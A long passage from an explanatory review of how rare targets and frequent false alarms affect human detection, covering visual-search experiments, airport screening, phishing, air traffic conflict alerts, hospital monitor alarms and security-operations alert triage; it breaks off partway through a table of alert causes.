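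The real shift is probably less than 1.8. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. As with the decision to answer an alarm, the best choice depends on the harm from a miss (M) and from a false alarm (N). At a prevalence of b, a person should say "threat" when the evidence is more than

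((1 − b) × N) / (b × M)

times as likely with a threat present as without one. If the two errors are equally harmful, this ratio is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would then miss 16% of threats at 50% prevalence and 90% at 1%, which is worse than most people do in experiments. But if a miss is 99 times as harmful, the ratio at 1% prevalence is 1 again, and the observer should still miss only 16%. So a strict criterion suits a letter search in which all errors count the same, and is dangerous at an airport.

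### Ending the search early

Hit and false alarm rates alone can't show whether people judged each item more strictly or looked at fewer items, because either change would lower both rates. Eye movements can help separate the two. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Peltier and Becker in which 10% of displays had a target. In 76% of the misses, people never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but failed to recognise it. Along with the faster "absent" answers, this suggests that people mostly miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon.

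Becker and colleagues tested this with a task that people couldn't end early. Some of their 193 participants searched still displays that stayed up for six seconds. Others watched shapes drift continuously across the screen and pressed a key only when they saw a target. Targets appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. People found 48% of the more common targets and 44% of the rarer ones, and the gap was about as large with moving shapes as with still ones. This small gap can't be due to early "absent" answers, since people watching the moving shapes never gave any.

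Becker and colleagues suggest that people glance over the whole display and look closely only at items that stand out or resemble the target enough. When targets are rare, an item has to stand out more to get a closer look. This would explain why people fail to look at rare targets even when they can't quit the search.

In a second experiment, participants looked for both Ts and Ls. Half the periods contained a target, but one letter was four times as common as the other. People found 41% of the common letters and 37% of the rare ones. The rare letter varied from person to person, so the difference wasn't due to one letter being harder to see. People can therefore miss a rare kind of threat even if they often find other kinds.

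The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a much larger gap in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, the rare and common items were different objects, and some may have been harder to spot than others.

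The evidence for a stricter criterion is also weaker in continuous tasks. If people demanded more evidence before reporting rare targets, they should give fewer false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no reliable difference in false alarms in their first experiment. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise reports no change in false alarms, although participants responded more slowly to rare targets and missed more of them. Participants in that study averaged about one to six false alarms per session, so a modest decrease would have been hard to detect.

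Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often notice the rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. They found that misses largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. If they were right, an undo button would prevent most misses. But Peltier and Becker report that two later studies failed to replicate the result, and that Mitroff has since published evidence of the prevalence effect.

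### What people learn from feedback

In many search experiments, people are told after each display whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that "absent" was correct, which teaches people how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in studies with this kind of feedback than in studies with none.

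Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared letter searches with and without feedback, with targets in either 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner. Without feedback, another 98 showed no reliable change in misses or in how soon they gave up, but they gave more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox suggests that people who find few targets and don't know whether they are right may suspect that they are missing some.

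Airport screeners rarely learn whether a bag they cleared held a knife, so experiments that tell participants whether they were right may overstate how much rarity increases misses at airports. A guard who sends someone to the fence after every alarm learns when a deer caused it, which is closer to those experiments. But rarity can increase misses even without feedback, since Becker and colleagues gave none and their participants still missed more of the rarer targets.

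### Lapses during long watches

People's attention can also slip during a long watch. Researchers call the resulting fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. It differs from the prevalence effect, which depends on how often targets appear and can arise early in a session.

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) measured how time on task and the rarity of targets affected detection by 24 volunteers at a US Air Force base. The volunteers watched lists of network addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already in its column. On average, they detected about 80% of matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. They detected 83% of matches when 20% of screen updates contained one, and 72% when 5% did.

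The difference in detection between common and rare matches appeared almost entirely at the faster of two paces. When updates came every 3.75 seconds, people detected 77% of the common matches and 56% of the rare ones. When updates came every 7.5 seconds, they detected 89% of both. This suggests that rarity reduces detection more when people are rushed, though each condition had only six people and the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance.

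Peltier and Becker's results suggest that lapses of attention play a minor part in short sessions. Their students took a 15-minute vigilance test, and how well they kept up their performance on it only weakly predicted how well they found rare targets. How well they found targets that were present in half of the searches was a much better predictor. Lapses could matter more over an eight-hour shift.

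European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. The breaks should limit how much screeners' performance declines over time, but they don't make threats any less rare.

### The prevalence paradox

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for the prevalence effect in email security. Participants did simulated office work involving sensitive personal information and handled 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. At 1%, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy declined roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

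Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Automation removes most attacks before a person sees them.
2. The attacks that remain are a smaller share of what the person examines.
3. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.
4. So the better the automation, the more likely the person is to miss an attack that gets past it.

This doesn't mean that better automation lets more attacks succeed. Suppose that 10,000 emails include 2,000 attacks, and that a person misses 10% of attacks when they make up 20% of the emails. Suppose also that the miss rate rises by 23 percentage points for every tenfold fall in prevalence. These rates are invented, but they follow the logarithmic pattern. If the filter never blocks a harmless email, the results are:

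| Attacks the filter removes | Attacks the person sees | Prevalence | Share the person misses | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 80% | 400 | 4.8% | 24% | 96 |
| 96% | 80 | 1% | 40% | 32 |
| 99.6% | 8 | 0.1% | 63% | 5 |

The person misses a much larger share of attacks as they become rarer, but the total number of misses falls in every row. A filter that halves the number of attacks would have to more than double the person's miss rate to increase total misses. In this example, halving the attacks raises the miss rate by only about seven percentage points.

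The paradox matters more for planning. A manager who installed the 96% filter and assumed that staff would still miss only 10% of attacks would expect eight to succeed, but 32 would. In practice, the number could be even higher, because the attacks that get past a filter may also be the ones that look most like ordinary email.

Adding harmless cases, by contrast, lowers the prevalence without removing any attacks. If the person had to examine 80,000 harmless emails instead of 8,000, along with the same 80 attacks, the prevalence would fall to 0.1% and about 50 attacks would succeed instead of 32. An attacker could try to do this deliberately. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues describe attackers who make malicious code resemble normal traffic, which can greatly increase false alarms. Sawyer and Hancock consider attacks that target the human operator in this way instead of the software.

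Lowering an alarm's threshold also adds harmless cases. Suppose that an operator checks every alarm in the worked example at the start, and recognises 90% of real events at the higher threshold, where half of the alarms are true, but only 60% at the original one, where 1% are. The operator would recognise 73 of the 81 events detected at the higher threshold, but only 59 of the 99 detected at the original one. The more sensitive setting would do worse even though the operator checked every alarm.

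However, the evidence that the effect occurs with email is thin. When 1% of emails were attacks, each participant received only three attacks, and Kaspersky, a security company, puts the whole sample at 33 students. If the groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks would rest on about 33 attack emails. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and attack rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, but found no significant difference between the groups in misses, criterion or sensitivity.

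One possible reason for the conflict is that deceptive emails are hard to recognise however common they are. In the experiments reported in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), low prevalence could influence how people classified emails, but detection was near chance throughout. If people already miss many attacks when attacks are common, the miss rate has less room to rise when they are rare.

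### Guards at alarm stations

Speed, Wheeler and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, studied a task much closer to that of an operator with mostly false alarms in *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021). Whenever a perimeter sensor goes off, guards at an alarm station watch video to decide whether the cause was an attacker or something harmless. Speed and colleagues warn that many false alarms can bias guards towards "no threat", but note that guards shown only alarms from real attacks might never see an alarm at all.

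The first experiment was a two-hour letter search of about 1,000 trials. Targets appeared in 500, 100, 10 or 1 of the trials, depending on the group. The last trial always contained a target, so the researchers could compare how people with different histories handled the same event. Overall detection followed the expected pattern, but detection on the final trial did not.

The second experiment used the same numbers with a simulated facility. Participants saw a live view and video from five seconds before to five seconds after each alarm. They then classified the event as an attack or a nuisance alarm caused by birds, other animals or weather. Speed and colleagues wanted professional guards but could recruit only 12 people from the laboratory's general staff, and the attacks were too easy to spot. The bias towards "no threat" still varied with prevalence roughly as the researchers expected.

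The experiment had too few people to show much about how often a real guard would miss an attack after 999 nuisance alarms. Its design suits that question well but requires many participants, since the final trial gives only one hit or miss per person. Estimating the detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 people in each group, for two hours each.

### When a detector marks the wrong place

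An alarm can also cause a miss by drawing attention away from the real threat. Some airport X-ray machines draw a frame around anything that might be explosive. If the framed object is harmless but the bag contains a knife somewhere else, a screener can correctly reject the alarm and still miss the knife.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with more than 110 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 realistic X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of these images, 12% contained a bomb, 6% a gun and 6% a knife. The detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 misplaced frames. The misplaced frames were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for another, and split evenly between the two for a third.

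The share of knives that screeners missed was about eight percentage points higher when some of the misplaced frames were on bags with weapons. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are easier to see. All three groups found between 90% and 93% of bombs. Screeners were much more likely to follow correct frames than misplaced ones, so they were neither ignoring the detector nor obeying it blindly. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misplaced frame may lead people to stop searching the rest of the image.

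The third group complicates this explanation, because it had half as many frames that could draw attention away from a weapon as the second group but was no better at finding knives. Huegli and colleagues think the second group may have learned that a wrong frame always meant a weapon elsewhere. Airport screeners couldn't learn that, because most bags with a false alarm contain no weapon.

Threats were also far more common in the experiment than at an airport, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm when threats are rarer. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in a simulated mammogram search. When cancers were rare, correct computer prompts reduced misses, but people missed a large proportion of cancers if the prompts were wrong.

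Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search, so the screener doesn't have to decide whether the alarm is true. The screener would still inspect the image for other threats. Their detector had a false alarm rate of 7%, and they think newer machines with rates of 5% or less would make the extra searches manageable.

### Seeded test threats

Airports also make threats less rare by adding fake ones. Software inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Huegli and colleagues report that these images, along with undercover tests using real objects, raise the prevalence of threats to about 2–4%. Without these tests, the prevalence would be tiny. Becker and colleagues cite one reported gun per 116,394 screenings.

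The best laboratory support comes from later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, as Peltier and Becker describe them. Of the seven methods they tried for reducing the effect, including making people search more slowly or in pairs, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. People then found more of the rare targets between the bursts, when they got no feedback. In another study, people also found more targets when researchers falsely told them that they had missed targets in 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty.

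Both methods also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had relaxed their criterion and were no better at telling threats from harmless items. The results from Peltier and Becker's letter search give a rough idea of how many extra false alarms to expect for each additional threat found. Suppose that seeded tests moved a screener's performance from the 10% row of that table to the 50% row, and that one bag in 100,000 contained a real threat. For each additional threat found, the screener would send about 8,900 more harmless bags for a search. Those extra searches might be worthwhile for bombs but not for small penknives.

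The tests probably also need to resemble the real threats. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, borrowed the idea of test probes from lifeguarding. Their participants watched pulsing grey discs for one that stayed faint too long, and some also had to report an occasional red circle. The extra task narrowed the gap between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones. Becker and colleagues' experiment with two letters also supports this, since finding many of one letter didn't remove the disadvantage for the other. A set of test images made up mostly of guns might therefore do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

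A common objection to inserting test images is that screeners learn to recognise them. The images might have odd edges or brightness, or the same few guns might appear repeatedly. Screeners' test scores would then rise without them getting better at finding real weapons. Huegli and colleagues used validated methods for merging the images, which should make visible seams less of a problem, but screeners could still memorise a small collection.

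None of these studies measured whether that happens. A study could do so by comparing each screener's score on inserted images with their score on real objects carried by undercover testers. Peltier and Becker cite 2015 tests at US airports with a miss rate of 95%. Without the same screeners' scores on inserted images, that rate doesn't show whether rarity, good concealment or something else caused the misses.

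Employers could also choose people who are good at finding rare targets. In Peltier and Becker's study, five measures, including visual memory and performance at 50% prevalence, accounted for about half of the variation between students. None of the five predicted more false alarms, so choosing people this way might avoid the main drawback of seeded tests. But the students were looking for letters, and nobody knows whether the same measures would identify good screeners or guards.

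Seeded tests could also make the cry-wolf effect worse. If a guard has to leave the station and drive to the fence before learning that an alarm was a test, the test is one more false alarm. It gives the guard practice in recognising an attack, but also another reason not to hurry next time. Telling the guard about the test as soon as they classify the video as an attack would keep the practice and avoid the wasted trip.

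## Mostly false alarms in air traffic control and hospitals

The volunteers in most alarm experiments worked for an hour or two and lost a few points if they chose badly. Air traffic controllers and nurses deal with alarms every working day and know that a mistake can kill someone. Their training might protect them from the cry-wolf effect, but their years of false alarms might also make them more prone to it. Researchers have looked for the effect in radar data from control centres and in video from hospital rooms.

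### Conflict alerts at five control centres

A controller's radar system gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to lose separation, meaning that they come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks for 497 of these alerts at five American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long the change took and whether the aircraft lost separation.

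The conference paper gives the share of false alerts as 47%, and a journal version from the same year gives 45%, with a range from 28% to 58% across the centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no sign that these controllers ignored more of the true alerts or responded to them more slowly, and losses of separation were no more common at these centres.

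A centre with more false alerts should have more non-responses even if controllers behave identically everywhere. Suppose controllers act on 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. They would leave 37% of alerts without a response at a centre where 28% are false, and 55% at a centre where 58% are false. The second centre would look more careless, although its controllers respond to true alerts just as often.

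The result is good news about these centres, but it doesn't contradict the laboratory findings. Even at the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true. Participants in Getty's experiment still mostly responded at once when 39% of alerts were true, so it gives little reason to expect delays at any of the five centres.

The comparison also rests on only about 50 true alerts at each of five centres, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. Radar tracks miss some responses, such as when a controller studies an alert and decides that the aircraft will pass safely, or warns a pilot who then holds course.

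### Acting before the alert

Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) had reported the same finding. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requested that study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. It used voice recordings as well as radar data, and covered 607 conflict alerts at five en-route centres and 17 facilities that handle traffic near airports. The two studies may share some data, since Wickens commented on the FAA analysis.

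Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route alerts and 44% of those near airports. In 67% of the cases where they did respond, they had acted before the alert. About a third of all alerts were so brief that the controller must have already solved the problem, or it had gone away by itself.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. Controllers' response rates give the same range. At en-route centres, controllers responded to 38% of alerts, and a third of those responses came after the alert, so only about 13% of alerts could have prompted a response. Near airports the figure is about 18%. The estimate can be much higher than the 47% of alerts that Wickens's group counted as false because even an alert about a real conflict is of little use to a controller who has already told one of the pilots to turn.

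Counting every unanswered alert as useless would hide a cry-wolf effect, because if controllers had stopped responding to alerts they no longer trusted, those alerts would be counted as nuisances too. The best evidence against such an effect is that none of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, meaning a breach of the separation rules for which air traffic control was responsible. But there were only between 270 and 380 unanswered alerts, so the true rate of operational errors among them could still be as high as about 1%.

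Both studies are consistent with controllers relying on their own view of the traffic. Keeping aircraft apart is their main task, and they are usually already watching the two aircraft when the alert sounds. Unlike the students in the cross-checking experiments, a controller often knows whether an alert is true, so how often past alerts were true matters less.

An alert is most valuable when the controller's own view is wrong because they have overlooked or misjudged a conflict. Such cases were probably a small part of either study's sample. Controllers' good handling of conflicts they had already seen is weak evidence of how they respond to one that takes them by surprise.

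### Alerts that are almost never true

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much worse system, which monitors high-altitude airspace in West Africa. It gave 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months of 2023, or about one a day. Three experienced controllers reviewed them all and judged two to be true. The predictive value was therefore 0.6%, far below any in the laboratory experiments.

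Most of the false alerts had the same cause. The system combines radar with position reports that aircraft broadcast, and when the two did not match, it sometimes showed one aircraft as two, apparently about to collide. In 229 alerts the system paired an aircraft with its own duplicate, and another 29 involved no real aircraft. The other 57 involved two aircraft, but 55 of those pairs were far enough apart. Some of these alerts occurred because controllers habitually closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace.

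False alerts with a visible cause are easier to dismiss safely. If a controller can recognise all 258 alerts that didn't involve two aircraft by glancing at the screen, the remaining 57 include both true alerts, and the predictive value rises to 3.5%, which is still low.

Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. Seven said they simply inhibited the alerts because there were so many, which is very like the cry-wolf effect. Nineteen of the 26 reported a higher workload, and ten said the false alerts made them less aware of the traffic situation.

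The survey has no response times, though, and it offered only two answers about behaviour. No incident occurred during the 11 months, but there were only two true alerts, so there was little opportunity for one. The controllers also had other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier. Someone with such alerts can reasonably give little weight to a last warning that is wrong 99% of the time, provided the earlier ones don't fail for the same reason.

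Some air navigation providers have also switched off their safety systems completely because of nuisance alerts, according to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided beside Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the timing of the conflict alert and of what the controller said:

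| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert begins |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight |
| 17 | The controller tells them to pass behind it, but a helicopter pilot presses the transmit switch and blocks most of the message |
| 15 | The crew report an aircraft in sight and ask to keep their own distance from it, and the controller agrees |

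The controller responded to the alert after about six seconds, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter's crew. He later told investigators that the alert had made him notice the helicopter was "way closer" than it should have been. But he never gave either crew a safety alert, the standard message that states where the other aircraft is and tells the pilot which way to turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that either crew could have acted in time if it had received such a message.

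Conflict alerts were common at this tower. It had five in the 18 minutes before the accident, and controllers reported many for aircraft not in conflict. Each alert looked and sounded the same however serious the situation was. The controllers had also long seen helicopters and airliners pass close together without harm. On two helicopter routes, the NTSB counted 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025.

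In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, her presentation to the board, Wilson (2026) calls desensitisation (the cry-wolf effect) "a concern", but the statement of probable cause doesn't mention it. The statement attributes the missing safety alerts to the heavy workload of one controller handling both helicopters and airliners, and to the lack of a way to assess risks as they developed. According to the report, asking a question also took less mental effort than composing a safety alert.

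The accident does show how a check can fail. The controller questioned the crew to find out whether the alert was true, and their answer reassured him. But he was already relying on their earlier statement that they could see the airliner, and the new answer came from the same people looking out of the same cockpit, so it added almost no independent evidence, unlike the radar. A study that measured only response time would have recorded this as a prompt response to a true alert.

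One accident can't show whether the controller would have spoken more forcefully if earlier alerts had been rarer. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of a conflict. This would help a desensitised controller by giving them a reason to take some alerts more seriously, and an overloaded one by leaving them less to work out.

### Nurses on video

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a set range. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues put up to six small cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours. An alarm needed action if it was right about the patient's condition and staff treated the patient or consulted a colleague, or should have done. The 2,445 alarms about patients'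 conditions were divided as follows:

| | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the patient's condition | 24% | 61% |
| Right, but no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Action needed | 13% | 1% |

Perfect sensors would remove only the alarms in the top row. More than 97% of the remaining alarms on the ward would still need no action.

In intensive care, 39% of blood-oxygen alarms needed action, compared with only 1% of heart-rate alarms, although 95% of the heart-rate alarms were accurate. A nurse outside the room couldn't tell which type of alarm had sounded, because the text message sent to her phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

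Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was there. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They then grouped the alarms by how many alarms needing no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours (fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or 80 or more). In both units, response times rose from each group to the next. The groups differed most among the slower responses, which suggests that nurses left more alarms waiting a long time rather than responding slightly later to every one.

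Some of these "responses" may have had nothing to do with the alarm. If a nurse ignored every alarm but looked in on the patient at random times, every 14 minutes on average, the median wait from an alarm to the next visit would be 9.8 minutes, and the middle half of the waits would run from 4 to 20 minutes. On the real ward, the middle half ran from 3 to 22 minutes. The ward's times look much like those of routine visits, though this doesn't prove that nurses ignored the alarms. In intensive care, the middle half ran from less than a minute to more than 14 minutes, which is too wide a spread for visits at a single random rate. Some nurses there may have responded at once to some alarms and left others, as participants did in the tracking experiments.

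Responding to alarms also takes time. Eighty alarms in two hours is one every 90 seconds from a single patient, and a ward nurse typically had two to four patients. A nurse who went to the room for every alarm could do nothing else. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and they say either could explain part of the result. Four of the 36 nurses also said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

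A larger study by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017), *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, recorded 38 nurses and 100 children on a ward for 551 hours. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Study*, 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Alarms went off about 21 times an hour, but one needed action only about every 11 hours.

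By the response-threshold rule, going to every alarm would be worthwhile if missing one that needed action was more than 234 times as bad as a needless visit. It plausibly is when a child has stopped breathing, but the action needed is often much less urgent. A slow response is also better than none, and each needless visit takes the nurse away from other children.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses in the 2017 study responded fastest when they were early in their shift, had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, or had already dealt with an alarm that needed action, or when the alarm warned of a lethal heart rhythm. These patterns don't all suggest the same explanation.

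### What "alarm fatigue" means

Hospitals call the problem alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review of 32 publications, found that definitions vary, but most describe sensory overload, emotional strain, and gradual desensitisation or reduced responsiveness caused by repeated exposure to frequent or useless alarms. Researchers mostly measured it with questionnaires and observation, and seldom with laboratory or physiological tests.

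Definitions like this combine a cause, a mechanism and a result. ECRI (2015), a patient-safety organisation, describes how Bonafide's team planned to measure alarm fatigue by comparing the response times of nurses who had heard few false alarms with those of nurses who had heard many. That comparison can show that exposure and slow responses go together. It can't show that anyone is fatigued, because at least three different things would produce the same result:

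| Explanation | Does the nurse notice the alarm? | What should restore quick responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory desensitisation | Less often | A rest from alarms, or a new sound |
| Reasonable discounting | Yes, but she thinks it is probably unimportant | Good evidence that more of the alarms need action |
| Lack of time | Yes, but she is busy | Fewer patients, or another nurse |

The 2017 results give each explanation some support. Nurses responded more slowly later in a shift, which is consistent with desensitisation, though nurses also get tired for reasons other than alarms. Nurses with one patient responded faster, which is consistent with lack of time causing slow responses.

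Discounting best explains why nurses responded faster after an alarm that had needed action, since that alarm is evidence that the patient's next one may matter too. Bonafide and colleagues had predicted this in the 2015 paper but had too few such alarms to test it. The faster responses to lethal heart rhythms also suggest that nurses could still tell alarms apart and judge how serious each one was. But nurses may have been faster after an alarm that had needed action only because they stayed closer to a patient who had just been in danger, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

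Researchers could separate the explanations better by recording all of a nurse's patients at once. Suppose one child's monitor has sounded 80 times in two hours, and then another child's monitor, which has been quiet, sounds. A nurse who discounts alarms based on each monitor's record should respond quickly to the second child. A nurse who has become desensitised to the sound, or who has no time, should be slow with both children. Looking only at moments when the nurse is free would separate those last two explanations, because lack of time couldn't cause a delay then. The researchers could also ask the nurse soon afterwards whether an alarm had sounded, since a nurse who remembers it and can say why she didn't go must have heard it.

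In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) tested a common remedy for alarm fatigue, adjusting a monitor's alarm settings to the patient. Ten nurses and 20 nursing assistants looked after three mannequins in a simulated hospital unit while doing other jobs such as phoning the pharmacy and entering blood results. One mannequin was connected to a monitor. Half of the participants worked with the default settings, which gave 18 alarms, and half with the adjusted settings, which gave 11. None of the seven alarms that the adjustment removed needed action.

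Participants dealt with 69% of the alarms under the default settings and 87% under the adjusted ones. They also made fewer errors and reported a lower workload under the adjusted settings. The higher percentage may not reflect a recovery from alarm fatigue, and it doesn't show that patients would be safer, because the paper doesn't report which alarms people missed. Eight alarms needed action in both conditions. The default group dealt with about 12 of its 18 alarms, and the adjusted group with between nine and ten of its 11. Both groups could therefore have dealt with all eight and skipped only alarms that didn't need action.

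The adjustment both reduced the number of alarms and raised the share that needed action from 44% to 73%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of discounting from that of a lack of time. Shanmugham and colleagues found that people who reported a higher workload dealt with a smaller share of alarms, but the default settings could have caused both the higher workload and the lower response rate. An experiment that kept the number of alarms at 18 and changed only how many needed action would test discounting directly.

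Until someone runs such experiments, "alarm fatigue" is a reasonable name for the problem but a poor explanation of it. A hospital that takes the term to mean sensory fatigue might change the alarm sounds, but that would do little for a nurse who has four patients and knows that one alarm in 235 needs a response.

### Why controllers and nurses may differ

Part of the difference is in the alarms themselves. Roughly half of the alerts at the five en-route centres were true, whereas between 0.4% and 13% of the hospital alarms needed action. The West African controllers had alerts about as poor as those on the children's wards, and some of these controllers said they inhibited the alerts. So the contrast may be due more to the quality of the alarms than to the professions. The shares are not strictly comparable, because a true conflict alert may need no action. By a stricter standard, 13–19%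 of American conflict alerts gave the controller useful information, which is about the same as the hospital's figure for intensive care.

The remaining difference is how easily people can check an alarm. A conflict alert flashes beside the two aircraft on a screen the controller is watching. A nurse who gets the word "monitor" on her phone has to leave one patient and walk to another to find out what is wrong. Controllers can also plan ahead, because aircraft mostly follow known routes and many conflicts are visible before the alert. A nurse in another room gets no similar warning before a child's oxygen falls.

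Researchers also measured responses differently, looking for a change in an aircraft's path in the radar studies and timing a nurse's arrival at the room in the hospital studies. Controllers might look much slower if they had to walk to another building to see the radar and researchers timed the walk. If a nurse judged an alarm from the corridor and correctly stayed where she was, the hospital studies would still count the time until her next visit as a slow response.

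Hospitals are now extending continuous monitoring to patients whom nurses used to check every few hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that wearable monitors help staff recognise deterioration earlier but create new difficulties, including alarm overload. If the additional patients are less ill than those already on monitors, the base rate of deterioration will fall, and an even smaller share of alarms will need action. Nurses could check an alarm without walking to the room if their phones showed the reading and its recent trend, but they would still have to stop what they were doing.

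## Sorting alerts in cybersecurity, by people and by AI

Checking alarms is the main job of analysts in a security operations centre, whereas a nurse has to leave other work to check one. The centre monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock, and analysts spend much of the day deciding which alerts are real.

An alert starts at a detector, such as a program that compares network traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. A central system collects alerts from every detector, along with activity logs and background information about the machines. It combines related alerts and puts them in a queue. According to Ndichu and colleagues, first-tier analysts do the initial sorting, known as triage, and escalate some alerts to more experienced colleagues, who investigate them. If the first analyst closes an alert, it may never be looked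 at again.

An alert can also go unanswered after staff pass it on. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe the theft of customers' card details from the American retailer Target in 2013. A new detector found the attackers' malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning it off is common, because centres that see many false alarms don't want a detector to interrupt the business by itself.

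### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often gave false positives, and 18 thought that automated systems couldn't do the preliminary analysis alone. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. Estimates in the survey varied widely. One respondent put real threats at one in every 100 alerts investigated, and another at one in four.

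The interviews showed that many of these "false positives" were correct detections of something harmless, which one analyst called "benign triggers". For example, a signature for outdated Java raises an alert at a company that knowingly keeps an old version. Another analyst had a customer who sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that an attacker can use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm.

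Benign triggers are nuisance alarms, and better pattern matching won't remove them. The centre can't switch off the drop-table signature, because a real attack would contain the same words. The analyst needs to know what the customer sells. Analysts at centres that serve outside customers often lack such knowledge, since each customer decides how much to share. Even in-house teams can lack it. One team investigated a burst of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

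Analysts who work for outside customers also have a reason to escalate too much. One engineer said that most are afraid not to report a suspicious alarm, and others mentioned possible fines. A miss is much worse for them than a needless report, so a low threshold for reporting makes sense. But each needless report is a false alarm for the customer, who may start to ignore the centre.

### 115 million alerts at a supercomputing centre

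In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured what analysts had previously mostly estimated. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022 with a gap of a few months. They also had the centre's reports on 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022, but only 11 of those occurred in the period the alerts covered.

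For the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, they worked out the causes:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
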